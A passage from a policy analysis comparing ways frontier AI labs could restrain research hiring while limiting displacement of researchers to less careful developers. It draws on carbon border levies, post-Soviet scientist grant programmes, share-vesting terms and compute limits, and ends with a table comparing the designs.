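
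Most economy-wide models still showed some carbon leakage with a charge on imports, because the charge does not stop fuel from getting cheaper. Hiring restraint has the same problem, since lower pay makes researchers cheaper for other developers to hire.

All these figures are forecasts, and the EU's border levy is too new to have tested them. The EU created the levy to replace free permits, and it has been fully in force since January 2026 (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). But importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 emissions until February 2027 and have until the end of September 2027 to hand them over (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*).

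On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the carbon border levy in 2028 to 417 products with a high steel or aluminium content, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Neder's *EU ETS amendments* (2026) reports that the European Commission and the member of the European Parliament in charge of the carbon market reform have both proposed more free permits.

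### A restraint that starts once enough employers have joined

A lab could promise to limit its hiring, but only once employers of, say, 80 percent of frontier researchers had made the same promise. The restraint would displace nobody before then, and no lab would have to fall behind alone. This partly addresses Belrose's worry about losses during a stop-gap, although the restraint would bring no benefit if too few employers joined.

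The leakage formula gives the coverage at which a restraint breaks even. If research is h times as dangerous at less careful developers, then

required coverage = 1 − ε / (η(h − 1))

The illustrative elasticities from the earlier examples (ε of 0.2 and η of 1) give a threshold of 60 percent if h is 1.5, 80 percent if h is 2 and 90 percent if h is 3. A promise that took effect at 60 percent would therefore backfire if less careful developers were twice as dangerous (h of 2).

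Each lab still has a reason to let the others join first, because an employer outside the agreement can hire the people its members give up. Setting the threshold so high that the agreement holds only if all the largest employers join would remove that advantage, because a large lab that refused would face rivals that were still hiring freely. However, it would also allow any one of those employers to block the agreement.

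Labs might also rush to hire before the limit began. The agreement could prevent this by counting hires made after the promise toward the limit. New startups are a harder problem, because they reduce the agreement's coverage without anyone breaking a promise. If the restraint lapsed whenever coverage fell below the threshold, a few well-funded startups could end it.

#### Who a US coalition would include

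An American coalition might include Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which signed a White House accord in September 2026. They promised controls and audits, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord does not limit hiring or create new legal requirements.

Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index belong to signatories. The other four, Mistral and the three Chinese developers, did not sign, and neither did Microsoft, Amazon or the new startups.

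Including Meta would make a large difference. At least 60 percent of the people in Zeki's data who left Google DeepMind went to companies that a restraint on all the signatories would cover, compared with 39 percent who went to Anthropic or OpenAI. Such a restraint would also reduce hiring at Meta and xAI, where each researcher hired may add more danger than one hired at Anthropic.

The companies have agreed on audits but are still far from agreeing on hiring. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the companies used their regular meetings to agree on staff numbers, they could face the same antitrust problem as the Silicon Valley employers. A joint limit would probably need legislation or an explicit antitrust exemption.

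### Paying researchers to stay away from less careful developers

Free emissions permits reward a factory for staying where it is. In hiring, the nearest equivalent is to pay researchers to do something other than work for a less careful developer. Western governments tried something similar with former Soviet weapons scientists, whose salaries collapsed after 1991.

They worked mainly through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which a group of countries and the European Union set up in 1992 to stop weapons scientists from taking their skills abroad, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. The center paid for research partnerships with foreign scientists and companies. In 2005 it approved 163 new projects worth $51.3 million, an average of about $315,000 each.

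#### What scientists said they would do

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tested whether Western grant programmes made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied.

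About a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. This included 12 percent of those with Western grants and 25 percent of the rest, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, so money alone may not explain the difference. Contact with foreign colleagues or the hope of another grant may also have mattered.

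The gap probably overstates what the grants achieved, because they were not awarded at random and scientists who already wanted to work with the West were presumably more likely to apply. The survey also recorded what scientists said they would consider doing rather than what they did. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the survey out of its institutes, which employed many of the people who worried Western governments most. The US State Department paid for the survey from its budget for the Center, one of the programmes under evaluation.

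There is little evidence on where weapons scientists actually moved. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. About 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but no one knew how many had gone to countries of concern (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology). Most people who left weapons work seem to have left the field, but AI researchers have much better-paid jobs available within their field.

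#### What grants changed

Better evidence on behaviour comes from a separate programme for scientists in basic research. In 1993 the financier George Soros's International Science Foundation gave more than 26,000 of them $500 each, roughly a year's pay. Applicants had to have published three articles in approved journals since 1988. Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) used this rule to compare scientists who just qualified with those who just missed out, for example because their earliest article appeared in 1987. She adjusted for the fact that some who qualified never applied.

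The grant more than doubled publications for scientists near the cut-off. It also raised the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of about 50 percent. Ganguli's published version (2017) likewise reports that the grants kept people in science and had lasting effects.

In the 2011 version, the grant had no significant effect on emigration overall. Among Moscow scientists who stayed in research, it cut emigration by 32 percentage points. But leaders of top research teams, who received another $1,000 to share with their colleagues, became 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive enough to find jobs abroad later.

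A grant for AI research close to the frontier would keep a researcher's skills current, and a less careful developer could hire that person when the money ran out. In Moscow, the grants reduced emigration but did not noticeably affect whether people stayed in science. These results are a better guide to AI than those from poorer regions because Moscow scientists had more alternatives.

#### What it would cost in AI

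A lab that hires fewer researchers saves on salaries and could spend the money on grants. Suppose restrained labs give up 300 researchers in the earlier case with 67 percent leakage, and offer each one $400,000 a year to do safety research at a university. That is near the top of the base pay Anthropic was advertising for staff software engineers. If half accept, the grants cost $60 million a year. Only 150 people are then looking for other work, so less careful developers gain 100 researchers instead of 200, and the leakage rate falls to 33 percent. The grants therefore cost $600,000 a year for each researcher they keep from joining a less careful developer.

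That is cheap by the standards of frontier AI, but the calculation is optimistic because the people most likely to accept are those who would have left the field anyway, and paying them prevents no displacement. The researchers whom rivals want most can earn far more than $400,000. A lab could reserve the grants for people with an offer from a less careful developer, but then applicants would have a reason to seek one.

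Even successful grants would not stop all knowledge from spreading. A National Academies publication on the Soviet programmes warned that one or two spies could do serious damage, and that hostile governments could also learn from scientists who were only travelling. Knowledge could also spread when domestic institutes trained foreign specialists (Parrish and Robinson, 2000). Russia closed one such course for Iranian students in 1998. Grants for AI researchers would need similar limits on consulting and on publishing training methods.

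### Terms that depend on where a leaver goes

A lab that restrains hiring could make its researchers more expensive for less careful developers to recruit, much as a border adjustment makes imports from places with weak climate rules more expensive. Employees who resign usually lose their unvested shares. The lab could let them keep those shares, or other benefits, unless they joined a developer below a stated safety standard.

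If a researcher would lose $10 million in unvested shares by leaving, a less careful developer would have to add about $10 million to its offer to compensate. A startup might not be able to afford that, but Meta probably could, since in 2025 it reportedly offered one researcher up to $1.5 billion over at least six years.

The terms can depend on how careful the new employer is. The EU reduces its levy on imports whose makers have already paid a carbon price at home, and its new rules explicitly count Turkey's carbon market, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026). A lab could let people keep half their shares if they joined a developer with middling practices. Less careful developers would then have a reason to improve, because better practices would make recruiting cheaper.

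Destination-based terms affect only people who have shares to lose. In the earlier example of a headcount cap, the 1,520 applicants the lab turned away would all be free to work anywhere. The terms would help more with restraints that make existing staff want to leave, such as a cap on pay or a limit on computing power.

#### Fairness, law and the safety standard

Taking away shares that researchers have already earned would be hard to defend, particularly if the lab's own restraint had pushed them out. It would do the most harm to those with few other offers, such as foreign researchers who need a visa sponsor. Letting departing researchers keep shares they would normally lose is fairer, because nobody is worse off than under an ordinary contract. But it also makes leaving easier for everyone, and some of those who leave as a result may still choose a less careful developer.

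A court could see the terms as a disguised non-compete clause. California, where many frontier researchers work, does not enforce non-competes. Extra benefits for researchers who leave seem legally safer than penalties, but a rival could still object that the lab was using safety as an excuse to keep its staff. If several labs agreed to adopt the same terms, they would also create an antitrust problem.

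The hardest question is who decides which developers are careful enough. A lab that set the standard itself could set it so that its strongest competitors failed. The Future of Life Institute's index is more independent, but a cut-off score of 2.0 would admit Google DeepMind by only 0.01 points, so a small change in one expert's grades could cost a researcher millions. Outside audits would be a better basis if auditors applied the same tests to every developer and published the results. Signing the White House accord would be too weak a test, since it would treat xAI and Anthropic as equally careful.

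Carbon policy has a similar measurement problem. The emissions behind an imported product are hard to observe, so the EU accepts standard benchmark values instead for its carbon border levy. Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues argue in *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements* that this makes the levy workable but less effective. A safety standard would face the same trade-off. A simple criterion, such as whether a developer lets outside evaluators test its models before release, would miss a great deal but be harder to dispute.

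### Limiting capabilities roles only

A lab can stop hiring people to make models more capable but keep hiring people to make them safer. It can then offer safety jobs to some of the people it would otherwise have turned away. This design has no close parallel in carbon policy.

Suppose restrained labs give up 300 capabilities posts, and 100 of the 300 people take new safety posts at the same labs. If less careful developers again hire two-thirds of those looking for work elsewhere, they gain 133 of the remaining 200. Leakage falls from 67 percent to 44 percent (133 ÷ 300), and the break-even hazard ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.25. The safety work should reduce danger further.

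This advantage disappears if the labs only relabel capabilities work as safety work. If the 100 people in safety posts do capabilities research, the labs have given up only 200 capabilities researchers, and leakage is back to 133 ÷ 200, or 67 percent. If half their work improves capabilities, leakage is 53 percent.

Relabelling can be honest, because some work improves both safety and the product. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer in some ways and also more useful to customers. Tools for checking the work of AI agents also let a lab run more agents. A manager under pressure to ship a model can easily describe such work as safety research, and the person doing it may agree.

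The EU extended its border levy to address a related weakness. A charge on steel but not on goods made from steel gives importers a reason to buy the finished goods instead. EUbusiness reports that the EU added goods for which carbon makes up at least 5 percent of the cost and which also pass tests for trade and emissions. Labs could likewise classify work by its effects rather than by job titles. They might count a project as capabilities research if it made training more efficient or raised a model's scores on general tests, whichever team ran it.

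Records of computing power would help check this, because they show which experiments a team ran. The US stem cell rules went further by requiring scientists to physically separate restricted work. That made relabelling harder, but duplicate laboratories cost money and slowed permitted research too. In AI, strict separation would also keep safety researchers away from the newest models, which are often the ones they most need to study.

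Researchers who care only about building more capable systems would still leave. A less careful developer might gain fewer people than under a general freeze, but they would be the ones most useful to it.

### Limiting training while keeping staff

A lab could also leave hiring alone and limit its training runs or the computing power it uses for capabilities research. This aims at the same slowdown as a hiring restraint without turning any researchers away.

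In the earlier equation, where research output depends equally on computing power and researchers, halving either one reduces output by 29 percent. A lab with 1,000 researchers could get that reduction by giving up 500 of them, but at a leakage rate of 67 percent, about 330 would go to less careful developers. If the lab halved its computing power for research instead, it would slow down just as much and initially lose nobody. Limiting computing power would be more effective still if researchers were poor substitutes for it, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests.

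Researchers told Axios that access to computing power was one of the things they cared about most, and the cut leaves each person at the lab with half as much. A rival that used to offer the same amount now offers twice as much as the lab does, and an additional researcher contributes 41 percent more there than at the restrained lab. Researchers who spend months waiting for experiments will notice the difference. If 330 later left for less careful developers, the limit on computing power would have caused as much displacement as the headcount cut.

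Giving researchers worthwhile work should reduce these losses. The lab could move the spare computing power to safety research, which is also how Amodei wants labs to use any extra time. It could also combine the limit with destination-based share terms, since the people at risk of leaving are existing staff. Neither would satisfy everyone, because some researchers joined to train the largest models and have no interest in testing them.

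Researchers who stay at a lab while it limits computing power could still plan experiments, improve code and test methods on small models. When the limit ended, the lab might run all the delayed work at once and recover much of the lost time. A permanent limit, or one that allowed computing power to rise only gradually, would prevent a sudden jump.

Computing power can also shift to less careful developers. If a restrained lab rents fewer chips, prices fall and those developers can rent more. The lab can avoid this by keeping the chips for safety research or for serving customers, though serving more customers brings in money for future training.

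Nobody has measured how many researchers leave when a lab limits training for safety. OpenAI's pause of some model work in August 2026 offers a chance to find out. A useful study would compare resignations from the paused teams with those from other teams at OpenAI, and record where the people who resigned went.

### The designs compared

The ratings below are judgements. Several designs can work together, and grants or destination-based terms only make sense alongside some other restraint.

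| Design | What it limits | Where those affected go | Likely displacement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze or headcount cap at one lab | Number of researchers | Any other developer, including careful ones | High | Weak: arithmetic, and a visa study that tracked employers, not applicants |
| Cap on pay | Salaries and shares | The highest bidder | High among the most sought-after people | Weak: Anthropic lost few people to Meta, but its share value was rising fast |
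| No-poach agreement among careful labs | Recruiting from one another | Most stay put; some go to outsiders such as Meta | Few people, but many relative to the small slowdown | Moderate on pay and movement, none on destinations |
| Excluding foreign nationals | Who can get a job | Other US developers, startups and labs abroad | High, with little or no slowdown in return | Weak: general evidence on migration |
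| Excluding new graduates | Who can get a job | Doctorates, software jobs and startups | Low at first | Weak: hiring trends at large technology companies |
| Joint restraint with a coverage threshold | Number of researchers at most large employers | Startups, foreign labs and other fields | None before it starts, then low to moderate | Weak for hiring; carbon models agree on the direction |
| Grants for people turned away | Nothing directly | Universities and non-profit research | Moderate, and lower if grants come close to industry pay | Moderate for Soviet scientists, weak for AI |
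| Destination-based terms | Benefits kept by leavers | Careful labs and other fields | Low among staff with valuable shares; no effect on rejected applicants | Very weak: only a loose parallel with border levies |
| Limit on capabilities roles | Hiring for one kind of work | Safety roles, or rivals doing the restricted work | Moderate, and high if labs relabel the work | Weak: US stem cell funding rules |
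| Limit on training or computing power, with staff kept | Research activity | Most stay at first | Low at first, then rising if researchers are idle | Weak: researchers' stated preferences and arithmetic |
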